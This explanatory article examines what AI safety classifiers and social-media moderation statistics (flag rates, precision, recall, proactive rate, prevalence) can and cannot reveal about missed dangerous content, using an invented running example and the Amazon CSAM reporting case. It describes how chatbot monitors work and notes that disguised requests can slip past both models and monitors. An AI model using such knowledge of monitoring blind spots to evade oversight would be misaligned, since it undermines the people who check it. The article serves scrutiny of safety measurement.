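# Whether screening hit rates reveal how much dangerous content gets past AI moderation and safety classifiers

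## What a screening process counts and what it leaves uncounted

Companies that run AI chatbots and social media platforms check what people write, upload and receive for dangerous content, such as malware, threats of violence or sexual images of children. Classifiers, which are models that sort text or images into categories, do most of the checking, and human reviewers look at part of what the classifiers mark. The companies then publish figures about this work, such as how many accounts they banned or how many reports they sent to the authorities. Nearly all of these figures describe content that the companies caught. To estimate how much got through, a reader first has to know what the figures count.

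An *item* is a single unit that the company screens, such as a message, a conversation, an account, an image or a post. A *screen* is any process that flags some items and lets the rest through, whether it uses a classifier, a human team or both. The running example is an AI service with 10 million conversations a month, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A conversation counts as dangerous here if the user asks for seriously harmful help, whether or not the model gives it.

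### The path of one conversation

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a hospital's computer network. The first obstacle is the model itself. Developers train it to turn such requests down, and each one it turns down is counted as a refusal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, reports that the model refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak tests, which are prompts that try to get round a model's training. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Neither figure includes requests from real users.

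A real-time classifier reads an exchange as it happens, scores each item, and flags any that score above a chosen *threshold*. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several such classifiers running at once on conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, each looking for one kind of harm. When a classifier flags something, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer altogether. This stage therefore produces separate counts of flags and blocks, and there may be far fewer blocks. Newer classifiers can add a third count, because Anthropic runs a model that uses little compute on every exchange and passes only the exchanges it flags to a more accurate model that uses more compute. A flag from the first model means little more than that the exchange needs a second check.

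The next stage is an offline monitor, which runs after the answer has gone out. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Anthropic. After each response, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a human should look and whether Claude refused, with a sentence of explanation. The monitor passes its flags on for investigation and blocks nothing by itself, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and searches the summaries for accounts whose behaviour looks harmful only in aggregate, as in an automated influence operation. This stage produces a queue of flagged conversations and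 accounts.

Trained staff then review the flagged items. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and they can find a violation, escalate the case or dismiss it. A *hit* is a flagged item that reviewers confirm is dangerous. The Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Metrics for Content Moderation* defines "incoming" as the volume flagged for review, "closes" as the decisions and "actions" as the decisions that led to a removal or some other measure. The association also warns that companies use the same names for different metrics.

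The content reviewers never see matters more for this question. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found in *Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023) that moderators commonly look only at content that a classifier has flagged or a user has reported. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) likewise states that review by the company's internal experts "occurs only when a classifier flags potential abuse". If the request about the hospital network gets past the classifiers, normally no one reviews it, and it appears in none of the later counts.

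Screening ends in bans and reports. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The company also bans people for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, so the total isn't a count of dangerous users. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. Appeals can expose wrongful bans but not missed violations, because users who get away with something don't appeal. On some social platforms, a person who reported a post can contest the decision to leave it up, but a chatbot conversation usually has no second person to complain about it.

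### Four cells and six rates

Each conversation is either dangerous or harmless, and the screen either flags it or lets it through, so there are four possible outcomes regardless of the number of stages. In the running example, we assume that the screen catches 80% of the dangerous conversations, that it also flags 7,200 harmless ones (an invented figure that keeps the sums round), and that reviewers judge every flag correctly.

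| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Dangerous | 800 (hits) | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 7,200 (false positives) | 9,991,800 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 9,992,000 | 10,000,000 |

All the basic rates are one number in this table divided by another.

| Rate | Meaning | Per conversation, in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| Flag rate | flags ÷ all items screened | 8,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.08% |
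| Precision | hits ÷ flags | 800 ÷ 8,000 = 10% |
| Recall | hits ÷ all dangerous items | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items | 7,200 ÷ 9,999,000 = 0.072% |
| Prevalence | dangerous items ÷ all items, before screening | 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.01% |
| Escape rate | misses ÷ all items let through | 200 ÷ 9,992,000 = 0.002% |

A real company can fill in the "flagged" column and the grand total. It knows that it let 9,992,000 conversations through, but not how many of them were dangerous; the example above assumes 200. The company can therefore calculate the flag rate and the precision from its records. It can also closely approximate the false-positive rate, because dangerous conversations are so rare that dividing the 7,200 false positives by all 10 million conversations gives the same 0.072%. It can't calculate recall, prevalence or the escape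 rate without knowing how many dangerous conversations it let through.

The rates can also leave very different impressions of the same month. This screen wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in a thousand, and yet nine of its ten flags are wrong, because harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by about 10,000 to one. Zhang and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 1% for their monitor. At that rate a screen would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations a month in the running example, where only 1,000 dangerous ones exist. (Their own precision is presumably much better than this suggests, since "potentially harmful" is a looser and more common category than "dangerous" is here.)

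The escape rate needs even more care, because it can be low even when the screen catches nothing. If the company switched the screen off, the escape rate would equal the prevalence, one in 10,000, and a spokesman could still announce that 99.99% of conversations were safe. An escape rate of about one in 50,000 therefore doesn't show by itself that a screen is excellent. Recall, the share of dangerous conversations that the screen catches, shows whether the screen is good or dangerous conversations were just rare.

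These figures also assume that the screen examines all 10 million conversations. The share of traffic it examines is its *coverage*, and a dangerous conversation it doesn't examine is also a miss.

### Two meanings of "hit rate"

People use "hit rate" for two of the six rates, the flag rate (flags per item screened, 0.08% in the example) and the precision (confirmed cases per flag, 10%). The two can move in opposite directions. If the screen flagged 8,000 more conversations next month and all of them were harmless, the flag rate would double to 0.16% and the precision would halve to 5%, but the screen would still have caught 800 dangerous conversations and missed 200.

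Precision also depends on where in the process it is measured. Meta's *Precision*, a page from December 2025, defines the metric as the share of content the company acted on that actually broke its rules, and uses 98% to 99% as an illustration. Such a figure describes decisions at the end of the process. In the running example, the classifier's flags have a precision of 10%, but after reviewers dismiss the 7,200 harmless conversations, the resulting bans have a precision of 100%. Both percentages describe the same screen in the same month, and neither includes the 200 misses.

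### Published prevalence

Social media platforms publish a figure meant to measure what got through, which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, named "prevalence". Meta defines it as the estimated percentage of content views that were of violating content, based on a labelled sample of views. Posts removed before anyone sees them don't count towards it, so the figure is closer to an escape rate than to prevalence before screening. Meta also describes it as the violating views "we didn't prevent". Facebook (2021) called it the company's most important metric, partly because the share of removed content that its systems found before any user complained "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

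If the 10 million conversations were posts, and the platform removed all 8,000 flagged posts before anyone saw them, the remaining posts would get 999.2 million views at 100 views each. The 200 violating posts that the screen missed would account for 20,000 of those views. Published prevalence would then be 0.002%, the same as the escape rate and a fifth of the true prevalence of 0.01%.

If one of those 200 posts goes viral and collects a million views, published prevalence jumps to about 0.1%, about fifty times higher, though the screen has missed as many posts as before. Meta weights by views because it assumes that harm grows with the number of times people see something. That assumption suits hate speech or nudity better than instructions for a weapon, where one attentive reader may be enough to cause harm. TSPA makes a similar point about human trafficking, where view counts understate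 the harm because offenders avoid a wide audience.

The two rates also treat timing differently. Facebook lists four reasons why people see violating content: the company found it only after they had seen it, it was waiting for review, a reviewer wrongly left it up, or nobody detected or reported it. Published prevalence includes all four. Only the last two are misses as the table defines them, while the first two can be late hits. A platform could therefore lower its published prevalence by acting faster on the posts it already finds.

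Other platforms have similar metrics. Ofcom's 2023 overview gives a "violative view rate" of 0.08% to 0.10% for YouTube and 0.03% for Snap, both across nearly all kinds of violation. Facebook's 0.08% covered only bullying and harassment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. They also don't carry over easily to chatbots, where a conversation typically has one viewer. Meta's measurement leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram, its platforms' closest equivalent to a chat with an AI model.

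### Messages, accounts and reports

A hit rate can change a good deal depending on whether it counts messages, conversations or accounts. OpenAI screens prompts, the model's answers and uploaded files, so one conversation can set off several flags, and one account can set off thousands. Suppose that 500 of the 800 hits in the running example were conversations with a single persistent user, each containing ten flagged messages, and that the other 300 came from 300 different people. The company could truthfully report that one user's activity as 5,000 flagged messages, 500 dangerous conversations or one banned account.

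Recall also changes when the company counts accounts instead of conversations. Recall per conversation is 80%, and the company has caught 301 accounts. If the 200 missed conversations belong to 200 other people, recall per account is only 60% (301 out of 501). If they all belong to people whom the company caught through some other conversation, recall per account is 100%, even though the screen is the same in both cases.

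For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and 126,226 pieces of content. Neither total is a count of offenders, and their closeness doesn't mean that each report contains one image or video. As OpenAI explained in its report on the first half of 2025, one report may contain many pieces of content, several reports may concern the same user or the same piece, and follow-up reports on serious cases add to the total.

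### Dangerous requests and dangerous answers

The remaining ambiguity is specific to AI services, where the dangerous item may be the user's request or the model's answer, rather than a post as on a social platform. Often a dangerous request gets a harmless answer because the model refuses. OpenAI's reports to NCMEC cover uploads and requests, so a report does not necessarily mean that a model produced anything illegal. Zhang and colleagues have the monitor record the harmful request and the refusal separately.

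The distinction can change how good a screen looks. Suppose the model refuses 700 of the 1,000 dangerous requests and answers 300, and an offline monitor flags 620 of the refused conversations and 180 of the answered ones. Recall is still 80% over all dangerous conversations, but it is 60% over those in which the user got dangerous help. Of the 200 conversations the monitor missed, 80 ended in a refusal and 120 in a dangerous answer. Lower recall on answered requests is plausible, because wording that disguises a request well enough to get past the model may also get past the monitor.

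Even the 180 answered conversations that the monitor flagged are only limited successes, because the user already has the answer and the company can only investigate or ban the user afterwards. If a real-time classifier raised the same flags and blocked those answers, the number of dangerous answers reaching users would fall from 300 to 120, but the hits, misses and recall would not change.

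## Why the number of hits cannot give the number missed

In the running example, we assumed the screen catches 80% of dangerous conversations. Without that assumption, 800 hits could mean 200 misses or tens of thousands.

The number of hits depends on how many conversations there are, what share of them are dangerous, and what share of the dangerous ones the screen catches:

hits = items × prevalence × recall

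800 = 10,000,000 × 0.01% × 80%

The company knows how many items it screened and how many were hits. Dividing hits by items gives 0.008%, which is prevalence multiplied by recall, and the company cannot work out either factor from the product alone. A prevalence of 0.04% with a recall of 20% also gives 0.008%, and so does a prevalence of 0.4% with a recall of 2%.

The misses follow from the same equation. The total number of dangerous conversations is hits ÷ recall, and the screen missed a share of them equal to 1 − recall:

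misses = hits × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

| If recall is | Prevalence | Dangerous conversations | Hits | Misses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 0.01% | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 50% | 0.016% | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 20% | 0.04% | 4,000 | 800 | 3,200 |
| 2% | 0.4% | 40,000 | 800 | 39,200 |

A rough estimate of recall is enough when recall is high. If the company knows only that recall is between 75% and 85%, it can still place the number of misses between about 140 and 270. When recall is low, a rough estimate leaves too wide a range to be useful, because a recall between 1% and 3% could mean anything from about 26,000 to 79,000 misses.

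An upper limit on prevalence would narrow the range, but it has to come from evidence other than the hit count. If we knew that at most one conversation in 2,000 was dangerous, there would be at most 5,000 dangerous conversations, so recall would be at least 16% and the misses at most 4,200.

### Why the flag rate and precision don't help

Companies sometimes also publish a flag rate or a precision figure, but these add no second equation for prevalence and recall. In the example, the flag rate is 0.08% and the precision is 10%. Their product is 0.008%, the same number we got by dividing hits by items. The two rates show how the screen arrived at its 800 hits, by flagging 8,000 conversations, a tenth of which were dangerous.

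Two hypothetical services have 10 million conversations each. The first has 1,000 dangerous conversations and the second has 40,000. Both flag 8,000 conversations and confirm 800 hits, so their flag rates and precision are identical, but the first misses 200 dangerous conversations and the second misses 39,200. Their false-positive rates are also almost the same, at 0.0720% and 0.0723%.

Reviewing the flags more thoroughly doesn't reveal the number missed either. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of job advertisements, shows the same problem outside content moderation. A language model labelled advertisements that it judged to offer remote work, and a researcher checking a sample of these would have found the label almost always right. Yet in some groups of advertisements, up to 26% of those without the label also offered remote work.

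Doctors call a similar problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity, the medical name for recall, comes out too high if doctors confirm only a test's positive results. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy and 5 turn out to have cancer. Counting only the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if those patients were typical of their groups, about 50 people with normal scans had cancer, and the scan's real sensitivity was only about 57%. That correction is shaky because it rests on five cases. If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, the first calculation would give 100%, however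 poor the scan. A company that reviews only flagged conversations would likewise calculate 100% recall, however much its classifier missed.

A filter can have high accuracy and still miss most harmful content if most of the content it screens is harmless. This is true even though accuracy, taken literally as the share of all decisions that are correct, also counts the items the filter lets through. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested the literal measure on a deliberately simple filter that looked for ten keywords in 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter removed 57,000 comments, 58% of them toxic (its precision), and nearly 95% of its decisions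 were correct. But it caught only 33% of the toxic comments (its recall). A filter that removed nothing would have been right about 94% of the time, because that share of the comments was harmless. Wei and colleagues could calculate the recall only because people had already labelled the comments that the filter left up.

Meta publishes figures of this kind. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and more than 90% of the removals on Facebook and 87% on Instagram were correct. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision, or share of removals that were correct, of around 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. Meta reasonably presents precision as a measure of over-enforcement, the removal of content that should have stayed up.

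The same figures are consistent with Meta missing few violations or many. Suppose Meta removed exactly 1% of all content and 90% of those removals were correct. Correct removals would then be 0.9% of all content. If recall, the share of violations that Meta removed, was 90%, the violations left up would be another 0.1% of all content. If recall was 30%, they would be 2.1%. Meta uses a separate labelled sample to estimate prevalence, its published measure of how much violating content people still see.

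### When the number of hits changes

The trend in hits depends on the same three quantities as the count, so it doesn't avoid the problem, although readers of transparency reports often hope it will. If the number of items, the prevalence and the recall each change by some factor, the number of hits changes by the product of those factors.

Suppose that traffic stays at 10 million conversations next month, but the number of dangerous ones doubles to 2,000 while recall halves to 40%. The company again records 800 hits, so a chart of hits would show no change, but its misses rise from 200 to 1,200. A new way of disguising requests could cause both changes by attracting more people who want dangerous help and making their conversations harder to detect.

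When hits rise, misses may have fallen or risen. Suppose hits go from 400 to 800 from one month to the next. If there were 1,000 dangerous conversations in both months and recall doubled from 40% to 80%, misses fell from 600 to 200. If recall stayed at 40% and the number of dangerous conversations doubled from 1,000 to 2,000, misses rose from 600 to 1,200.

Companies tend to explain such rises by pointing to better detection. In the second quarter of 2020, the amount of hate speech Facebook found doubled on its main platform and rose from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million on Instagram. Guy Rosen, the company's vice president of integrity, attributed the increase largely to progress in automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*. He may well have been right, but the Instagram count would have risen just as much if detection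 hadn't improved and people had posted four times as much hate speech.

OpenAI's reports to NCMEC rose even faster, from 947 in the first half of 2024 to 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. OpenAI pointed to more review capacity, image uploads and growth in users. More users mean more items, and image uploads may raise prevalence as well as the number of items, because they give people a new way to send illegal material. More review capacity raises the share of cases that end in a report. All three explanations are plausible, but the 79-fold increase doesn't show how much each contributed, or whether the number of unreported cases rose or fell. The article cautions that a rise can also come from changes in automated moderation or in the criteria for reporting.

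Enforcement can also fall while the danger grows. The Federal's *Unmasking of Facebook letting problematic content slip past its radar* describes internal Facebook documents about conflict between religious communities in India. Hate speech in Hindi and Bengali rose sharply in March 2020 and users were reporting more of it, but Facebook's action on Bengali content had "fallen off almost completely". Someone who saw only the number of actions might have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

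### The proactive rate

Social media companies publish another percentage that is easy to mistake for recall. Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this metric as the share of the content or accounts the company acted on that it found before users reported them:

proactive rate = content acted on that the company found first ÷ all content acted on

For hate speech on Facebook, the rate rose from 23.6% when Meta began publishing it to over 97% in 2021. That is a real change, since Meta used to depend mostly on complaints from users. But a post that neither Meta's systems nor a user notices is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Meta acknowledges that the rate doesn't reflect violations it failed to detect.

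Suppose the running example were a social platform where the company found 776 of the 800 hits itself and users reported the other 24. The proactive rate would be 97% whether there were 200 misses or 39,200.

The proactive rate can also rise because users report fewer posts. If they reported only 12 of those 24 posts and nobody found the other 12, the company would act on 788 posts, and these misses would raise the proactive rate to 98.5%. Conversely, Meta notes that the rate might fall if user reporting improves.

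Meta gives a more extreme example, in which spammers share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. If Meta detects the link before anyone reports it, the proactive rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even if the detection technology hasn't changed. To use invented numbers, suppose Meta normally acts on 1 million posts a month and finds 900,000 of them before users report them, a proactive rate of 90%. Adding 10 million spam posts to both figures raises the rate to 10.9 million out of 11 million, or about 99%, although Meta is no better at finding the other, harder 1 million posts.

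The number of proactive hits also depends on how user reports are credited. If a user reports a Facebook page and reviewers then find violating posts on it, Meta counts those posts as proactive unless someone reported them individually. The rule is defensible, but it means a user's complaint can lead to hits that count as the company's own discoveries.

The gap between the proactive rate and recall became a public dispute in 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, filed complaints with the American securities regulator. One complaint, described in CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, cited an internal study estimating that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform. Another internal document estimated that the company deleted less than 5%. Both estimates are compatible with a proactive rate of 97%. If people publish 5,000 hateful posts and the company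 acts on 100, 97 of which it found before users reported them, the proactive rate is 97%, recall is 2%, and 4,900 posts remain.

The leaked figures should also be read with some caution. They became public as extracts in a complaint by Haugen's lawyers, and they don't all measure the same thing. Gizmodo describes one estimate of 3% to 5% as a share of the *views* of hate speech, and it covers only what automated systems removed. Facebook objected that counting removals ignores the posts it shows to fewer people because they might be hate speech, and it pointed to a published prevalence of 0.05%. The objection was fair, since removals weren't the company's whole effort, but Facebook didn't give a different figure for recall. Published prevalence, like the escape rate, can be low even when recall is low.

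Meta still reports this metric. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The other 8%, about 13 million, came down only after a report. These figures don't show how many scam ads ran without Meta or a user ever identifying them.

Critics can misread the rate just as companies can. Social Media Today took a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying to mean that more users were seeing violating posts. This may be true, but a drop could also mean that users were reporting more. (Published prevalence for bullying on Facebook did rise in the third quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the increase largely to changes in how reviewers were labelling the samples.)

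The proactive rate, the share of hits found by a company's own systems rather than by user reports, would be close to useless for chatbots. A chatbot conversation has no second person to complain, so nearly all hits would come from the company's systems, and even a terrible classifier could have a proactive rate near 100%.

### What hits do establish

A count of hits, like a count of recorded crimes, is useful but incomplete. *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, by Plumb, Facebook's head of product policy research, summarises a review by outside experts. They found the company's metrics reasonable, including the amount of content acted on and the proactive rate. But they pointed out that law enforcement looks at crimes committed without its knowledge as well as those it knows about, and they recommended that Facebook add similar metrics.

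The number of hits sets a minimum for the total number of dangerous conversations. If reviewers confirm 800 dangerous conversations and are right each time, there were at least 800, and prevalence was at least 0.008%. If only 91% of those confirmations were right, the minimum drops to 728. A company also has to count each case only once, which is a problem for totals such as OpenAI's, where several reports can concern the same piece of content. The minimum for missed conversations is still zero, because 800 hits are consistent with a screen that caught everything.

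Hits can also show a trend if recall is stable, even if the company doesn't know what recall is. If hits rise from 800 to 1,000 while traffic and recall stay the same, dangerous conversations and misses have both risen by 25%, whether recall is 80% or 2%.

It is hard to know whether recall is stable. A company can hold its thresholds, rules and staffing constant, but it can't stop its users from changing their wording. Even if nothing changes, two months that average 800 hits can easily differ by 80 or so by chance, and by far more if a few persistent users produce many of the hits. A rise from 800 to 850 is therefore weak evidence of a real change, even if recall is stable.

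A single confirmed hit can prove that a new kind of misuse exists. Meta's report for the first half of 2026 describes a network in Pakistan that used AI to identify targets, write in several languages and generate realistic video for nationalist propaganda. But how common this kind of misuse is remains unknown, and networks that escape detection may work differently from the one Meta caught.

### Zero hits

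A count of zero is the hardest to interpret. If prevalence multiplied by recall is zero, either there was nothing dangerous to find or the screen could not find it.

With small numbers, luck is a third possible explanation for zero hits. If the screen has the same independent chance of catching each dangerous conversation, the probability of zero hits is (1 − recall) raised to the power of the number of dangerous conversations. Suppose three people ask a chatbot for help with a biological weapon in one month. A screen with a recall of 80% would miss all three less than 1% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%), so a month without hits would be fairly good evidence that there weren't three such conversations. A screen with a recall of 2% would miss all three 94% of the time. Even with 100 such conversations, it would have about a 13% chance of recording no hits.

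So zero hits are reassuring only when the company has separate evidence that the screen can detect the content in question. For some kinds of content, there may be no working screen. According to an internal Facebook record quoted by CBS News, much of the material posted in India comparing Muslims to pigs and dogs was neither flagged nor removed because the company had no classifiers for Hindi or Bengali. Without a classifier, the number of hits stays at zero no matter how much of this material people post.

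## How thresholds and rule changes move the hit count

Even with a working classifier and the same conversations, a company can change its number of hits by raising or lowering the classifier's threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more dangerous conversations but also flags more harmless ones. Changing the rules on what counts as dangerous can change the number just as much.

### One classifier at three thresholds

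Suppose the company in the running example tries a new classifier on its 10 million conversations. The scores of the harmless conversations follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) centred on 0, and the scores of the 1,000 dangerous ones follow another centred on 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each group score within one point of their centre. Because the curves overlap, no threshold separates the two groups completely.

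| Threshold | Dangerous, flagged (hits) | Dangerous, let through (misses) | Harmless, flagged | All flags | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 841 | 159 | 227,479 | 228,320 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 500 | 500 | 13,498 | 13,998 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 159 | 841 | 317 | 476 | 33% |

The threshold with the highest precision also misses the most dangerous conversations. If the company raised its threshold from 3 to 4, it could truthfully announce that its flags had become nine times more precise and that it was wrongly flagging 98% fewer harmless conversations. Hits would also fall from 500 to 159 because the company would be missing 341 more dangerous conversations each month, but a reader might take the drop as a sign that users were behaving better.

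Higher precision can also come from a better classifier. If dangerous conversations scored around 4 instead of 3, a threshold of 4 would catch 500 of them with the same 317 false positives, a precision of 61%. A reader who saw only the rise in precision from 3.6% to 33% or 61% couldn't tell whether the company had improved its classifier or just raised the threshold.

### Average and marginal precision

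The precision in the table is an average over all flags, from blatant cases to borderline ones. *Marginal precision* is the share of dangerous conversations among the extra flags a company gets by lowering its threshold, and it is usually much lower than the average.

Lowering the threshold from 4 to 3 adds 13,522 flags, of which 341 (2.5%) are dangerous. Lowering it from 3 to 2 adds 214,322 flags, of which another 341 (0.16%) are dangerous. In this second step, reviewers would have to read about 630 extra flags for each extra dangerous conversation. A manager going by the average precision of 3.6% at threshold 3 might expect about 28.

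If the threshold is 3, a conversation that scores exactly at the threshold has about a 0.9% chance of being dangerous. At that score, the bell curve for dangerous conversations is about 90 times as high as the one for harmless conversations, but there are 9,999 harmless conversations for every dangerous one, so the chance is 90 ÷ (90 + 9,999). The same calculation gives about 15% at a score of 4 and about 0.04% at a score of 2.

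These figures give the company some evidence about what it misses, because conversations just below the threshold are probably much like those just above it. If 15% of the flags at the threshold are dangerous, the company is almost certainly letting through many dangerous conversations that it could find with little extra review. But harmless conversations are so numerous that the figure can be low even when the company misses many dangerous ones. At threshold 3, fewer than one borderline flag in a hundred is dangerous, and the screen still misses 500 dangerous conversations.

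Economists encountered the same distinction when studying police searches, where the "hit rate" is the share of searches that find drugs or weapons. The economist Gary Becker proposed what became known as the outcome test for discrimination. Applied to policing, the test is that if officers search one group on weaker suspicion than another, their searches of that group should succeed less often. But a hit rate is an average over everyone the police searched, whereas discrimination concerns the least suspicious person they were willing to search. Researchers call this the infra-marginality problem.

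Suppose officers search every driver who has at least a 10% chance of carrying drugs, and judge these chances correctly. Of the drivers they search in the north of a city, half have a 10% chance and half a 50% chance, so 30% of searches succeed. In the south, half have a 10% chance and half a 20% chance, so 15% succeed. The outcome test would suggest bias against southern drivers, although the officers applied the same standard everywhere. The test can also miss bias. If the officers lowered their threshold to 5% in the south, and half the drivers they searched there had a 5% chance and half a 55% chance, the hit rate would be 30% in both places.

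For the same reason, a change in a screen's precision doesn't show that its threshold has changed. If the number of dangerous conversations doubled to 2,000 and the threshold stayed at 3, precision would rise from 3.6% to 6.9%. The company would be no more selective than before, and its misses would double to 1,000.

### Amazon's million reports

Before training AI models on data from the public web in 2025, Amazon scanned the data for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), using a deliberately low threshold. It checked "billions of pieces" of content, according to its transparency page for that year. The scan compared hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files, with a database of known abuse images. Some hash systems also accept near matches to catch cropped or compressed copies, and a threshold sets how close a match has to be.

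The scan flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed all of them from its training data and reported them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. In *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, a Bloomberg article published by The Star, a spokesperson said that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold" to avoid missing anything and that this produced a high percentage of false positives.

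In an April 2026 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said its staff had reviewed the flagged items and judged 99.60% of them to be false positives. They confirmed 4,376 as CSAM, and the company retracted the other 1,093,671 reports. The scan's precision was therefore about 0.4%, roughly the same as at threshold 2 in the example. The retraction cut Amazon's reports for the year, across all its businesses, from 1,120,171 to 26,500.

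A low threshold makes sense for cleaning training data, because a company with billions of items loses little by discarding a million harmless ones. It works much less well for reports to a clearing house, where somebody has to deal with each one. NCMEC couldn't easily spot the mistakes itself, because the reports included neither the files nor their hashes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), law enforcement couldn't act on any of the 1.1 million reports.

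Amazon was an extreme case, but other companies also over-reported. NCMEC complained that TikTok routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation, and that Meta had failed to deal with false positives from a tool for finding users who lie about their age. Companies have a reason to over-report, since the legal and reputational penalties for missing CSAM are severe.

### How one scan changed a national total

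NCMEC received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, an early edition of its *Generative AI (GAI)* gave a total of 1.5 million, about 22 times the 2024 count. But 1.1 million of those reports came from Amazon, so the totals alone don't show how much the problem grew.

The misunderstanding began with figures for the first half of 2025. In July, the New York Times gave a total of 485,000 AI-related reports under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". NCMEC later put the half-year figure at 440,419, up from 6,835 a year earlier, according to HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI*. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper issued a correction the day after its article, in which it said only that the total also included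 attempts to create such material.

About 380,000 of the 485,000 reports came from Amazon, which told Bloomberg in January 2026 that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox, which companies ticked for images that a model had produced, for users' attempts to produce them and for suspected CSAM in training data. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn calculated that at least 78% of the half-year's reports had involved no AI-generated CSAM. A study Pfefferkorn co-wrote the year before had found that companies used the checkbox in different ways.

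Her letter first described Amazon's reports as matches to known images of real victims. She soon added that many might not be CSAM at all, and Amazon's review later showed that nearly all were false alarms. People had therefore misread the same reports twice, first as AI-generated abuse images and then as real abuse images in training data.

A later edition of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", which is about what remains of the 1.5 million without Amazon's reports. It divides them as follows:

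| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Users altering or engaging with a CSAM file through AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
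| AI involved, but unclear how | 200,000+ |

NCMEC can't tell what part AI played in about half of these reports. In the earlier edition, this unclear group was only "more than 133,000" reports, and the categories left about 70,000 of the non-Amazon reports unexplained. NCMEC has probably since moved those into the unclear group.

The lower total is a better guide, but people still misread it. In November 2026 Childlight, a child-safety institute hosted by the University of Edinburgh and UNSW Sydney, published figures showing that AI-linked child sexual abuse reports rose by more than 8,400%, from 4,700 in 2023 to over 400,000 in 2025. Its researchers cautioned that changes in detection and reporting might have contributed to the rise and that not every report involved an AI-generated image, according to IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026).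 But Infobae's *Las denuncias por material de abuso sexual infantil generado con IA* (2026) described all 400,000 as reports of AI-generated material.

The comparison with 2024 may now understate the increase instead. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024, and if it ticked the AI box on all of them, that year's total of 67,000 still includes them. Removing Amazon from both years would then show an 11-fold rise, from about 36,000 to 400,000. Removing it only from 2025 shows a sixfold rise.

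### Threshold or volume

Reports from Amazon's AI division rose 36-fold between 2024 and 2025. Either a lower threshold or scanning more data at the same threshold could have caused the increase. Amazon's transparency report for 2024 already describes scanning training data for known child sexual abuse material, so the practice wasn't new in 2025.

In the example, the same rise in flags affects hits and precision differently depending on its cause. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 raises the number of flags from 13,998 to 228,320. The company would get just as many flags if it kept the threshold at 3 and screened 163 million similar conversations instead of 10 million. With the lower threshold, hits rise from 500 to 841 and precision falls from 3.6% to 0.4%. With the extra conversations, precision stays at 3.6%, and hits and misses each rise to about 8,200.

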